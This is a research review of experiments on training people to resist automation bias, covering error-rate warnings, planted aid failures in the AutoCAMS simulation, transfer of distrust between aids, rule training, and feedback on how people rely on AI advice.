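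People who expect more errors do seem to follow fewer of them. In Skitka's comparison of people with and without the aid, participants who thought it had given more wrong directives had followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44 among 39 people). But people who check more also discover more errors, so the checking may have produced the belief. The first experiment by Vicente and Matute suggests that an accurate belief is not enough to stop people following wrong advice. The students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong advice most often, yet their average estimate of its error rate afterwards, 22 per cent, was closer to the true 16.7 than that of either informed group. The "80% correct" group estimated 35 per cent, even though it had read that the rate was 20.

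People also can't tell from the error rate which answers are wrong. Someone who knew the AI was wrong one time in six, and so rejected one recommendation in six at random, would catch fewer than two of its ten errors and reject about eight of its 50 correct answers. The students who read "20% wrong" rejected wrong advice more often without rejecting more of the right advice, so they must have been looking at the tissue. The warning gave them a reason to look, and they could judge the advice from the picture. People who can't judge a case for themselves can only trust the aid a little less every time, which makes their decisions worse if the aid is usually right.

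An overall error rate can also hide a pattern that would be more useful to know. The AI in these experiments was wrong on every picture with one particular mix of colours and right on all the others, but "20% wrong" does not show which pictures to check. With a warning that described those pictures, people would have known where to concentrate. Vicente and Matute did not test such a warning, but an organisation that keeps records of its aid's errors could write one. The records have to be current, because people may still be reading a warning after the fault has been fixed. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which people who had read a warning about bias were less likely to trust a model that was fair.

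## Letting people see the aid fail during practice

A trainer can warn people that the aid can be wrong and also let them see it fail during practice. Most of the evidence on this comes from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, which used versions of one simulation. The experimenters warned all participants that the aid could fail, so the results show what seeing a failure adds to a warning.

### The AutoCAMS simulation

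The life-support simulation described earlier is called AutoCAMS. Hockey and colleagues developed the original version to study how stress affects people doing complex work. In the version most relevant here, the aid names the fault and, once the student confirms the diagnosis, controls the failing subsystem and orders the repair. Before confirming, the student can click on the raw data to check the diagnosis, but doesn't have to. Telling two similar faults apart often depends on comparing one reading with another. Meanwhile, the student also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a "communication link" icon that appears about twice a minute.

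The alarm stays red after a wrong repair, so anyone who accepts a wrong diagnosis finds out about a minute later. Many aids used at work give no such signal, which affects how a trainer can use failures.

### False diagnoses during training

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first full test in 2008, with 24 participants. During training, one group saw the aid give false diagnoses, while the other only heard that failures might occur. In the test afterwards, the group that had seen false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. That group did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent, according to Bahner and colleagues' summary of a 2006 conference paper that appears to describe the same experiment.

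It is less clear that the training prevented errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 per cent of the participants, or five people, followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis in the test. With so few errors, and assuming the groups were equal in size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five people were in the same group. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey concluded that experiencing the aid's failures in training reduces complacency but may not remove it.

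*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), however, lists exposure to automation failures among countermeasures that have had "little success". If success means fewer errors, the experiment with 24 people gives no strong reason to disagree, but a later, larger experiment does.

### One failure at the start of the session

Manzey and colleagues divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. It then gave one group five correct diagnoses over half an hour and the other 20 over two hours, followed in both cases by a wrong one. The remaining two groups had the same runs of correct diagnoses without the early failure. The table gives the number of students who followed the final wrong diagnosis.

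| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Early failure | No early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 (0%) | 6 of 22 (27.3%) |
| 20 | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| Both | 2 of 44 (4.5%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |

Reichenbach and colleagues' 2010 conference paper covers the same 88 students and contains the same table, so the two publications should count as one experiment.

At face value, seeing a single early failure kept about one person in six from following the next wrong diagnosis. That is a large effect for an exercise that takes a few minutes, but it is based on only eleven errors in total. Manzey and colleagues' chi-squared test gave p < 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives p = 0.049.

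Six of the seven errors that separate the groups come from the half-hour sessions. In the longer sessions, after 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differ by only one person. The early failure may have stopped protecting people within two hours, but with numbers this small, chance could easily have produced the pattern (an exact test of whether the effect differed between short and long sessions gives p = 0.16).

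The checking data, which come only from the two long-session groups, show no sign of such a decline. When the aid was right, students who had seen the early failure skipped 2.6 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 8.0 per cent for those who had not, and this gap did not change significantly over the two hours. The more thorough checking did not take significantly longer.

The aid was always right in the practice trial, and the early failure was the first fault of the real session. In a course, the failure would come during an exercise, and trainees might dismiss it as something the instructor had arranged. Failures in an exercise can still work, because in the experiment with 24 people and the one on missed alarms, the failures came during training and people were more careful afterwards. But the fall from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent came from a failure that people had no reason to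 think of as an exercise.

### Two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues propose that two feedback loops govern how much people check the aid, which could explain why one failure has more influence than a warning and a long run of successes.

In the first loop, good advice from the aid leads people to trust it more and check it less. Since the aid is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, so they skip more. The more reliable the aid, the longer this can continue. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes the same problem with software that helps doctors prescribe, where greater accuracy may reduce errors overall but also makes clinicians less likely to catch the errors that remain.

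The second loop starts when the aid fails. People then trust it less and check more. Manzey and colleagues expected this loop to be much stronger than the first, because earlier experiments had found that even one failure could lower trust considerably.

The slow recovery of trust after the early failure, described above, fits this account well. In that case, one failure cancelled about 20 successes. If this were always so, trust would rise over time in aids that are right more than about 95 per cent of the time and fall in less accurate ones. This is only a rough guide, because the second failure lowered trust less than the first.

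The evidence that successes reduce checking is weaker. Neither long-session group checked significantly less over the two hours. Among students who had seen no early failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 successes than after five. The first loop predicts the opposite, though the difference is only three people. Students in the first experiment also did not cut back on the indispensable readings.

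The experiment supports the claim that a failure makes people check more, but the idea that they gradually become careless remains mostly a hypothesis. This may well happen over months at work, where nobody is watching and the aid is right hundreds of times in a row, but a two-hour laboratory session is too short to show it. If it does happen, people's renewed trust in the aid could eventually undo the training.

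### Why more checking is not enough

Some people open the right reading and still don't take in what it shows, which limits how much training can help if it only gets people to check more. This limit can be estimated because the Berlin experimenters recorded whether each person who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings needed to refute it.

| Experiment | People who followed the wrong diagnosis | Share who had not checked fully |
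|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 | 39% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 | 55% |
| Bahner and colleagues, missed alarms | 17 | about 80% |

Training that made everyone open every necessary reading, but changed nothing else, could have prevented at most 39 per cent of the commission errors in the first of these experiments, 55 per cent in the second and about 80 per cent in the third. The real figures would probably be lower, because some people who skipped a reading would have missed the contradiction even if they had opened it.

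The evidence that people look without seeing depends partly on memory, because it comes from a questionnaire that students answered when the experimenters stopped the simulation. Five students had checked fully and still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, and four of them could not report the readings correctly. Of the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

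This comparison may exaggerate the difference in attention, because people who have just found a contradiction have good reason to remember it, while people who have accepted a diagnosis may misremember a reading as consistent with it. But the reading times in the first experiment also suggest inattention, and they don't depend on memory.

Seeing a failure may improve attention as well as checking. In the second experiment, seven fewer people followed the final diagnosis in the early-failure groups than in the others. Incomplete checking accounted for only six errors in the whole experiment, so more complete checking can't explain all seven. A gap of one error is very weak evidence, but the possibility is worth testing because it would make seeing a failure in practice more valuable than learning a rule about which readings to open.

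An instructor could also train attention directly with the experimenters' questionnaire, by pausing an exercise just after the trainee's decision and asking what the readings were and whether they fitted the diagnosis. To do well, trainees would have to understand the readings, not just click through them. The experimenters used the questions to measure attention, so it is unknown whether they also improve it.

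### Does seeing errors make people distrust the aid?

Letting people see an aid fail may lead them to stop using it, even when it is better than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which people abandoned fairly simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and judged them more harshly than a human adviser. Other studies have found algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm to human judgment. The outcome depends on the circumstances, including whether people can override the algorithm.

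Anthis and colleagues measured how an AI tool's errors affected what people would pay to use it. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid to use the tool to produce them, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what using the tool is worth to them.

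| Errors seen in ten attempts | Mean bid | Expected winnings if the tool keeps failing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Both increases in the number of errors lowered the bids by a statistically significant amount, which is reasonable because a tool that fails more often is worth less. Going from one error to five reduced the expected winnings by 20 cents but the bids by only six cents. People bid less than the tool seemed to be worth at every error rate, and the shortfall was largest among those who had seen the fewest errors. If seeing errors had made people overreact, the shortfall should have been largest among those who had seen the most.

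The comparison has limits. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have expected to succeed less often than the tool had in the demonstration. Everyone also saw at least one error, so the experiment can't measure the harm done by a first mistake, which is the main subject of research on algorithm aversion.

Bidders could only use the tool or not use it, since they couldn't check a diagram and fix it before it counted. An AutoCAMS student who becomes suspicious can open the flow meter and then accept the diagnosis if it is right. A failure should do less harm where checking is quick, because people who doubt the aid can check it and keep using it. Where they can't check, the same failure may make them use the aid less.

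The Berlin results are fairly encouraging on this point. After the early failure, students checked more without taking significantly longer. In the missed-alarm experiment, distrust of the alarm did not spread to the diagnoses. But in the experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues measured trust, checking and acceptance of the wrong diagnosis, not rejection of correct ones. Anyone who trains people with failures should measure that too, because general distrust would do harm by leading people to reject correct advice.

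### Choosing the failures

It makes sense to include one or two failures at first. Manzey and colleagues used one, and Bahner and colleagues had the aid miss two of ten faults, but neither experiment compared different numbers. In the missed-alarm experiment, people who had only heard a warning did almost as well at their second missed alarm as people who had practised with two, so one failure of a given kind may provide most of the benefit. The results of Anthis and colleagues suggest that each further failure makes people somewhat less willing to use the tool.

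Trainees may also assume the aid performs at work as it does in the exercise. If the aid fails twice in ten cases during training but once in a hundred on the job, the instructor should explain that the exercise contains extra failures and give the real rate.

Whether the planted error is on an easy or a hard case seems to matter less. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, since a tool that fails at something easy looks unpredictable. The mean bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, not a significant difference. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI more. For training, the error should at least be one that trainees know enough to catch. The Berlin students had learned to diagnose every fault by hand before they used the aid, and the 88 in the second experiment had also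 passed a 45-minute practical test.

The argument for letting people see the aid fail early is that they see it before they form a good first impression of the aid. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

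These effects are far larger than those in AutoCAMS, but it isn't clear how much the ten good suggestions contributed. All the radiologists saw the good suggestions first, so there is no comparison group that started with an error. A late failure can also work. In the missed-alarm experiment, the people who had only heard a warning met their first failure after a completely reliable practice and nine more correctly reported faults, and most of them caught the next failure. Someone who has come to rely on the aid may even learn more from seeing it fail. An early failure is still the safer choice for a course, because trainees then start work knowing that the aid can fail.

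The failures in these experiments came without notice, although everyone knew the aid was imperfect. If the instructor says in advance which diagnosis will be wrong, trainees can study what a wrong diagnosis looks like, but they don't find out whether they would have caught it. A sensible sequence would be a general warning, then an unannounced failure, then an explanation of which readings contradicted the aid. The experiments support the first two steps together, but the explanation is an addition they did not test separately.

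Whatever the timing, trainees have to notice the failure. In AutoCAMS, a wrong diagnosis becomes obvious when the alarm stays red after the repair, but a missed alarm can pass without anyone realising. Bahner and colleagues therefore asked trainees to write down every fault they found, and after each 20-minute practice unit the experimenter used these records to give them feedback on their detection. Radiologists and chatbot users can also miss failures, because a wrong answer often looks the same as a right one. Unless someone points out the errors they accepted, they may finish the exercise believing that the aid was always right.

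## Whether protection carries over to other errors and tasks

The errors people meet at work will rarely match the ones they practised on. The same aid may fail in a different way, another aid may fail, or the error may come up in a different task. Researchers have directly tested whether protection carries over to another kind of error by the same aid, but only with small groups. The evidence on other aids and other tasks comes mostly from experiments designed to answer different questions.

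### Another kind of error from the same aid

The missed-alarm experiment by Bahner and colleagues is the most informative test. All 23 students had heard that the aid could fail, but only one group had practised with missed alarms. The students then faced 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

Practice with misses reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm from 80 to 18 per cent, but by the second the two groups had nearly the same error rate. The students who had practised with misses also checked the system more often while the aid was silent, requesting about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 in the other group.

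None of this helped the students catch a wrong diagnosis. During the first nine faults, both groups opened only about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to check what the aid told them. When the aid then misdiagnosed a fault, 17 of the 23 students (74 per cent) followed it, split almost equally between the two groups.

That equal split is weak evidence by itself. With so few people, the experiment would have detected a fall from 75 to 45 per cent at most about one time in three. By then, both groups had also experienced two missed alarms during the test, so the comparison was no longer between people who had experienced misses and people who hadn't. The checking scores are better evidence because they come from before the first miss. The large number of students who accepted the last diagnosis is also informative, because the same aid had failed twice in the previous four faults.

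The Berlin group's 2006 experiment, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during practice, had the opposite pattern. The table compares people whose practice included failures with people who only heard a warning.

| Failures in practice | Checking the aid's diagnoses | Looking at the system while the aid is silent |
|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses (2006) | More | No increase found |
| Missed alarms (2008) | No difference found | More |

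One likely reason is that comparing readings after an alarm doesn't give people practice in watching the system unprompted, or vice versa. Bahner and colleagues also found that students who made omission errors were no more likely than the rest to make a commission error, and that students who caught the wrong diagnosis had not watched the silent system any more closely than those who missed it.

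Bahner and colleagues regard this selectiveness as desirable, because people should be able to distrust an unreliable function and still use a reliable one. The students had good reason to trust the diagnoses, since every diagnosis they saw during practice was correct. They learned what the exercise taught, but it left out one of the ways the aid could fail.

An experiment published in 2016 trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system and tested them a week later. One group trained with an aid that always worked, another with an aid that misdiagnosed faults, and a third with an aid that missed them. In the three-hour test, people faced both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with misses were very prone to automation bias when the aid misdiagnosed a fault. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did.

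Practice with misses therefore gave no useful protection against wrong diagnoses, but it didn't necessarily do harm. It could do harm if people who have learned to worry when the aid is silent feel reassured when an alarm does come on. But wrong diagnoses misled most of the Berlin students, whichever practice they had, so a high error rate after practice with misses would be a sign of harm only if it were clearly higher than the rate after practice with a reliable aid.

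The 2016 experiment gives another reason not to judge a course by how much people trust the aid at the end. The groups differed in trust after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

False alarms may affect people's behavior more broadly than misses do. In an experiment with 32 undergraduates, an aid that gave false alarms changed both how they responded to its alarms and how much they relied on it when it was silent. An aid that missed problems appeared to change only how much they relied on it when it was silent. The experiment tested the use of a faulty aid, not training, so it doesn't show that practising with false alarms would help people catch problems the aid misses. People may instead start ignoring alarms, including correct ones.

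### Another aid

Research on people who use several aids at once gives some clues about transfer between aids. Researchers distinguish component-specific trust, where one aid's failure lowers trust only in that aid, from system-wide trust, where it lowers trust in the other aids too. They mostly treat the spread of distrust as a problem because the other aids in their experiments work perfectly. A trainer might welcome some spread if the next aid also makes mistakes.

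Experiments conflict on whether losing trust in one automated aid also lowers trust in others. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews experiments going back to the early 1990s. In the earliest, Lee and Moray had people supervise a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others. Later experiments with aircraft gauges and drones mostly found that one unreliable aid also lowered trust in reliable ones, though by less. This happened even when people received feedback on each aid's performance, or when the drones differed in colour, size and wing shape.

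In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013), participants watched eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was right 70 per cent of the time and the other seven were always right. The errors of the single faulty aid affected how participants used the other seven, and false alarms had a larger effect than misses.

This seems to conflict with the results from the Berlin students, who kept their distrust of the alarm separate from their trust in the same device's diagnoses. A possible explanation is that people generalise between aids that do the same job. Eight gauge monitors can all fail in the same way, whereas an alarm and a diagnosis fail differently. If so, practice with one alarm system might carry over better to another alarm system than to the first system's diagnoses. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it doesn't fit an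 experiment by Muir and Moray, cited by Bahner and colleagues, in which distrust spread between separate functions of one system.

A change in people's reported trust may also spread further than a change in their behaviour. Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through voice assistants. The automation worked perfectly in every room during the first block, but in the second block it worked only 60 per cent of the time in one room. Students who heard a single voice throughout the house changed their trust ratings for every room, while those who heard a different voice in each room lost trust only in the faulty one. Yet both groups cut back their use of the automation only in the faulty room, so trust ratings alone would have overstated the transfer in the single-voice group.

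Distrust can also spread between unrelated algorithms. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one performed badly, people became less willing to use other, unrelated ones, which the paper calls a "one bad apple" effect. But avoiding an algorithm is not the same as checking it, and someone who avoids every algorithm after seeing one fail loses the benefit of the good ones.

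An aid can also change after people have learned to work with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that an AI's advice is reliable for elderly patients. If an update introduces errors for those patients, the doctor's experience becomes misleading, even if the new version is more accurate overall. In the paper's user experiments, updates that conflicted with what people had learned could make the human and the AI perform worse together. Training that teaches people where an aid tends to fail could become misleading in the same way.

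People may also adjust to a change in reliability on their own and lose the caution that training gave them. In another process-control experiment, 40 people trained for three hours with automation that was reliable either all the time or half the time. They then worked with automation that was 100 or 60 per cent reliable. The automation's reliability in training had little effect on their performance or complacency in the test. They became complacent when the automation worked perfectly during the test. Even when people knew the system, its current behavior seemed to matter more than the failures they had seen in training.

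No published experiment appears to have let people practise with one aid's failures, then given them a different aid and counted how many of its errors they caught. Research on several aids shows that distrust can spread from one aid to another, but not that people get better at telling the second aid's wrong advice from its right advice.

### General rules for unfamiliar faults

A trainer can teach rules general enough to apply to new failures, rather than hoping that practice with particular failures will carry over. Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues tested this in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance* (2008) with 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies, whose average age was about 18. The trainees used CAMS, the simulation from which AutoCAMS was developed, and had to diagnose faults themselves with a printed guide.

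All the trainees had about four hours of training and practised the same five faults. For 25 minutes, one group learned six short rules while the other heard how the European space programme selects astronauts. Three of the rules concerned diagnosis, such as "Beware confusing one fault state with another!", and three concerned keeping the system stable, such as "Take action even if the situation is unfamiliar!". The instructors explained the rules, asked trainees to think aloud about where each rule applied, and corrected trainees who used a rule wrongly. A week later, the trainees faced three faults they had practised, three new ones of similar difficulty and two complex ones that they could not repair.

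| Result in the test a week later | Taught the rules | Not taught the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses, practised faults | 30% | 48% |
| Wrong diagnoses, new faults | 44% | 58% |
| System control failures, new faults | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| System control failures, complex faults | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Forgotten records of the oxygen tank level | 24% | 17% |
| Fatigue, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 54 | 37 |

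The rules reduced wrong diagnoses overall, and the benefit was not significantly smaller for new faults than for practised ones. Across the three new faults each trainee faced, the rules prevented about two wrong diagnoses for every five people. The evidence for the new faults alone is weaker, because the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.09.

Despite this improvement, trainees who had learned the rules were more tired and controlled the system less well during new and complex faults. They also seemed to forget more of the routine tank readings, though this difference was not quite significant. Sauer and colleagues suggest that using the rules took more mental effort and that the two sets of rules conflicted, since the diagnosis rules encouraged reflection and the control rules encouraged action. A course that teaches people to check an aid could similarly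 lead them to neglect other work, and a test that measured only their diagnoses would not detect this.

The trainees could also see the rules during the test, on a card beside each screen, on three posters and on a slide projected onto the wall. The experiment therefore tested training and reminders together. That may be a sensible combination for a workplace, but the experiment doesn't show that people would remember and use the rules without the reminders.

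*Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance* (Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues, 2010) compared other ways of preparing people for new faults. Forty students trained on CAMS and were tested immediately, after two weeks and after six weeks. One group practised each of five faults five times. A second group did fewer exercises and switched between focusing on diagnosing the fault and on keeping the system stable. A third group did the same, but during some exercises the instructor also froze the simulation, asked what state the system was in and what to do next, and then discussed the answers.

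The drilled students did better on the faults they had practised than on new ones, while the students whose simulation had been frozen did better on the new ones. This suggests that repeating a few faults may not be the best preparation for different ones. The pattern was significant at the usual 5 per cent level for diagnostic speed, but only at a lenient 10 per cent level for diagnostic accuracy. The three trainings did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and there was no untrained group.

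The freezing exercise used by Burkolter and colleagues, which resembles the idea of pausing the simulation to ask trainees what they have just read, had one rather discouraging result. In the later tests, they froze the simulation again and asked everyone about its current and future state. The students who had practised answering such questions did no better than the others. The practice may still have helped them with new faults in some other way, but it didn't measurably improve the awareness it was supposed to train.

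Neither experiment gave people an automated diagnosis to accept or reject. Both tested whether people could find unfamiliar faults, which is necessary for catching an aid's error but not sufficient. The Berlin students could diagnose faults by hand and still followed wrong diagnoses. The new faults also occurred in the same simulation, so the trainees faced new problems in the same job. No experiment appears to have tested whether practice with an aid's failures in one job makes people less prone to automation bias in another.

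Chatbots make this question more pressing because people use the same aid for many tasks. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a legal citation has to guess how reliable its arithmetic is. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) reports a survey on such guesses. Respondents saw an answer from a person or a language model, without knowing which, and predicted whether the same source would answer another question correctly. Their confidence matched the results better when the source was a person than when it was one of the language models of the time. A planted error may therefore show people that a chatbot can fail but give them the wrong idea of where it will fail next.

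### Practising the failures of each function

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every automated function and the ways it can fail. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software warns about dangerous drug combinations and also suggests doses. If doctors practise only with wrong doses, they may learn to check the suggested dose but still assume that a combination is safe when no warning appears. The course would need at least one exercise with a wrong dose and one with a missing warning. It would also have to teach what to look up in each case, because doctors who can spot a wrong dose won't necessarily know how to find a missing warning, or the reverse.

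To plan such a course, a trainer can list what the aid does, how each function can fail and what independent information would reveal each failure. If no such information is available, practice can't teach people to catch the error, and the organisation needs another safeguard. The test afterwards should include each kind of failure on the list and report the results separately. The Berlin training worked against only one of two errors, missed alarms and wrong diagnoses, but averaging the results would have made it look moderately effective against both.

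The recommendation is a reasonable inference, but in the experiments behind it, each trained group practised with only one kind of failure, so they don't show whether people who practise with both learn to handle both equally well. Checking every diagnosis leaves less time for monitoring the system when no alarm has sounded, so people may do one at the expense of the other. A trial could compare practice with missed alarms, with wrong diagnoses and with both, giving each group the same total training time.

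## Giving people feedback on how they rely on advice

People learn little from practicing with a faulty aid if they never find out which of its errors they accepted. If the aid doesn't show them, a trainer can tell them whether their decisions were right, whether the aid was right, how they used its advice, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

### What each kind of feedback shows

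Suppose a doctor looks for fractures in ten X-rays. For each one she gives her own answer, sees an AI's answer, then gives a final answer and says how confident she is in it.

| Cases | Her first answer | AI's advice | Her final answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Right | Right | Right | 80% |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Right (switched) | 60% |
| 6–7 | Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept her own) | 90% |
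| 8 | Right | Wrong | Wrong (switched) | 70% |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | Right (kept her own) | 90% |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 80% |

If a person who uses an AI for advice learns only whether her decisions were right, she might know that she got six right and four wrong, but not that she made one error by following the AI's wrong advice, two by rejecting its correct advice, and one independently. If she blames the AI for all four, she will trust it less, even though two of them came from trusting it too little.

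If she learns only that the AI got seven right, she might decide to follow it every time, since she got six right on her own. That would raise her score to seven, but she would accept all of its wrong answers, including the one she now rejects in case 9.

A record of her reliance counts both kinds of mistake. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the user's first answer differs from the AI's. It defines overreliance as the share of wrong advice the user switches to, and underreliance as the share of right advice the user doesn't switch to. The doctor followed wrong advice in one case out of two and rejected right advice in two out of three. These rates are based on only five cases, because she and the AI agreed from the start in the other five. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also leaves such cases out. Her record therefore omits case 10, although checking the AI's answer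 might have exposed the error.

Feedback on confidence compares her average confidence of 80 per cent with the 60 per cent of answers she got right. She was also slightly more confident in her wrong answers (about 83 per cent) than in her right ones (78 per cent), so feeling sure is no reason for her to skip a check. But this feedback doesn't show how the AI affected her answers. She could also become perfectly calibrated by saying "60 per cent" every time, without making better decisions.

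A trainer can combine these forms of feedback. When the answer is yes or no, a doctor who learns whether she was right and remembers the AI's advice can work out whether the AI was right, but she would have to keep a tally to notice a pattern. The reliance record is the most useful summary for reducing automation bias, provided she can also go back to the cases behind it.

### Learning whether to trust an assistant

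Researchers have rarely tested whether feedback improves how people rely on advice. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten had a condition in which people learned the correct answers, and none compared people who learned them with people who didn't. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks without practice or feedback.

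Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The experimenters told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how persuasive it still was.

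When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, not a reliable difference. The questions were too hard for people to spot the bad advice easily. In a preliminary test, 90 students got only 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing, although their average confidence was 64 per cent.

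Participants in Jones and colleagues' study expected to see the correct answer after the fifth conversation too, so the feedback wasn't withdrawn before the test. But they made their final decision before seeing that answer, so the result reflects what they had learned from the first four conversations. It doesn't show whether they would remember it the next day.

The experiments also give little sign that people learned to tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Chatbots arguing for the right answer had an advantage over those arguing for a wrong one only when people were already very confident in their own answer. In the first experiment, some students heard a chatbot argue for a wrong answer after it had been right four times. Their confidence shifted towards that answer by about 46 points, as much as the average shift towards chatbots with the same record. They had learned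 from accurate feedback that the chatbot was reliable, which left them vulnerable the first time it was wrong.

Most aids in use are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The same experiment found a less clear difference between a chatbot that had always been right and one that had been right half the time. People's confidence moved 14 points further towards the more accurate one, but the share of people it persuaded was not significantly higher.

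To judge individual answers, people probably also need to know why an answer was wrong. In the studies that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, people who had feedback as well as the AI's explanations tended to do better than either they or the AI did alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. People who had explanations but no feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The first estimate is uncertain (its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48), and the studies differed in many other ways, so feedback may not be the cause of the difference.

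The kind of explanation seems to matter too. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a paper on how people learn by checking an AI's claims, summarises two experiments. In one, by Gajos and Mamykina, people made a decision and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. They learned no more than people who were told only whether they had been right. In the other, Buçinca and colleagues contrasted the right answer with a likely misconception, and people later made better decisions without the AI. A trainer reviewing errors that trainees had accepted could do the same by explaining why the wrong answer looked convincing and what evidence ruled it out.

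### Showing people that they overestimate themselves

Feedback can also correct people's view of their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial for people who overestimate their ability at a task. The 249 participants answered multiple-choice questions about short arguments, first alone and then with an AI's advice, in sets of six, four and six. For half of the participants, the middle four were a tutorial that showed them the correct answer, their own answer and the AI's, and, if they had been wrong, explained why the correct answer was better. The others answered the same four questions without feedback. Nobody received feedback on the last six questions, so these tested whether people had learned from the tutorial, though only a few minutes later.

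Before the tutorial, people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32 per cent of disagreements, compared with 53 per cent for people who judged their score correctly. Overconfidence was therefore associated with underreliance. A tutorial that lowers people's opinion of their own performance could make them follow an AI more, which helps when the AI is right but could increase automation bias when it is wrong.

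The tutorial appeared to improve people's self-assessment. Among the 87 people who took it after misjudging their first score, the average misjudgment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Some of that drop would have happened without the tutorial, because people who are far off on one set of six questions are often closer on the next. This is called regression to the mean, and comparing the same people before and after a tutorial can't separate it from learning.

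People who had underestimated themselves did worse after the tutorial, falling from 73 per cent correct to 55, while those who had overestimated themselves rose from 46 to 51. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have given the first group an illusion of being better than the AI. Regression to the mean could also explain the fall, because people who do unusually well on six questions are more likely to have underestimated their score and would tend to do worse next time even without a tutorial. Consistent with this, both groups moved towards the overall average of 57 per cent.

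The comparison with the untrained participants doesn't have this problem, and in it the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or on any measure of reliance. The tutorial might have helped some people and harmed others, as the paper proposes, or it might have had very little effect on anyone. A trainer who uses such a tutorial should at least show people the AI's accuracy alongside their own score, because they can't tell from their own score alone whether the AI is more accurate than they are.

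Showing people both scores has some appeal for this reason, but the evidence for it is thin. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 18 people a running chart of their own and an AI's performance while they answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. The abstract lists the chart among the features that significantly improved accuracy, but its p-value was 0.092. The study also compared people's final answers with those they gave before seeing any AI advice, so even a clear improvement could have come from the advice. People saw the chart before giving their final answer to each question, so the result doesn't show whether they learned anything they could use without it.

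### Teaching people where a model fails

People can't tell from a model's overall accuracy which of its answers to doubt, so several researchers have tried to teach them the kinds of cases it tends to get wrong.

The least specific version is a general lesson about machine learning, which gives learners no feedback on their own decisions. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied such lessons in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. He and colleagues review research that suggests some kinds of tutorial can help some people. In one experiment they cite, a brief session on how a model's performance can vary between kinds of data reduced overreliance on the model in cases unlike its training data.

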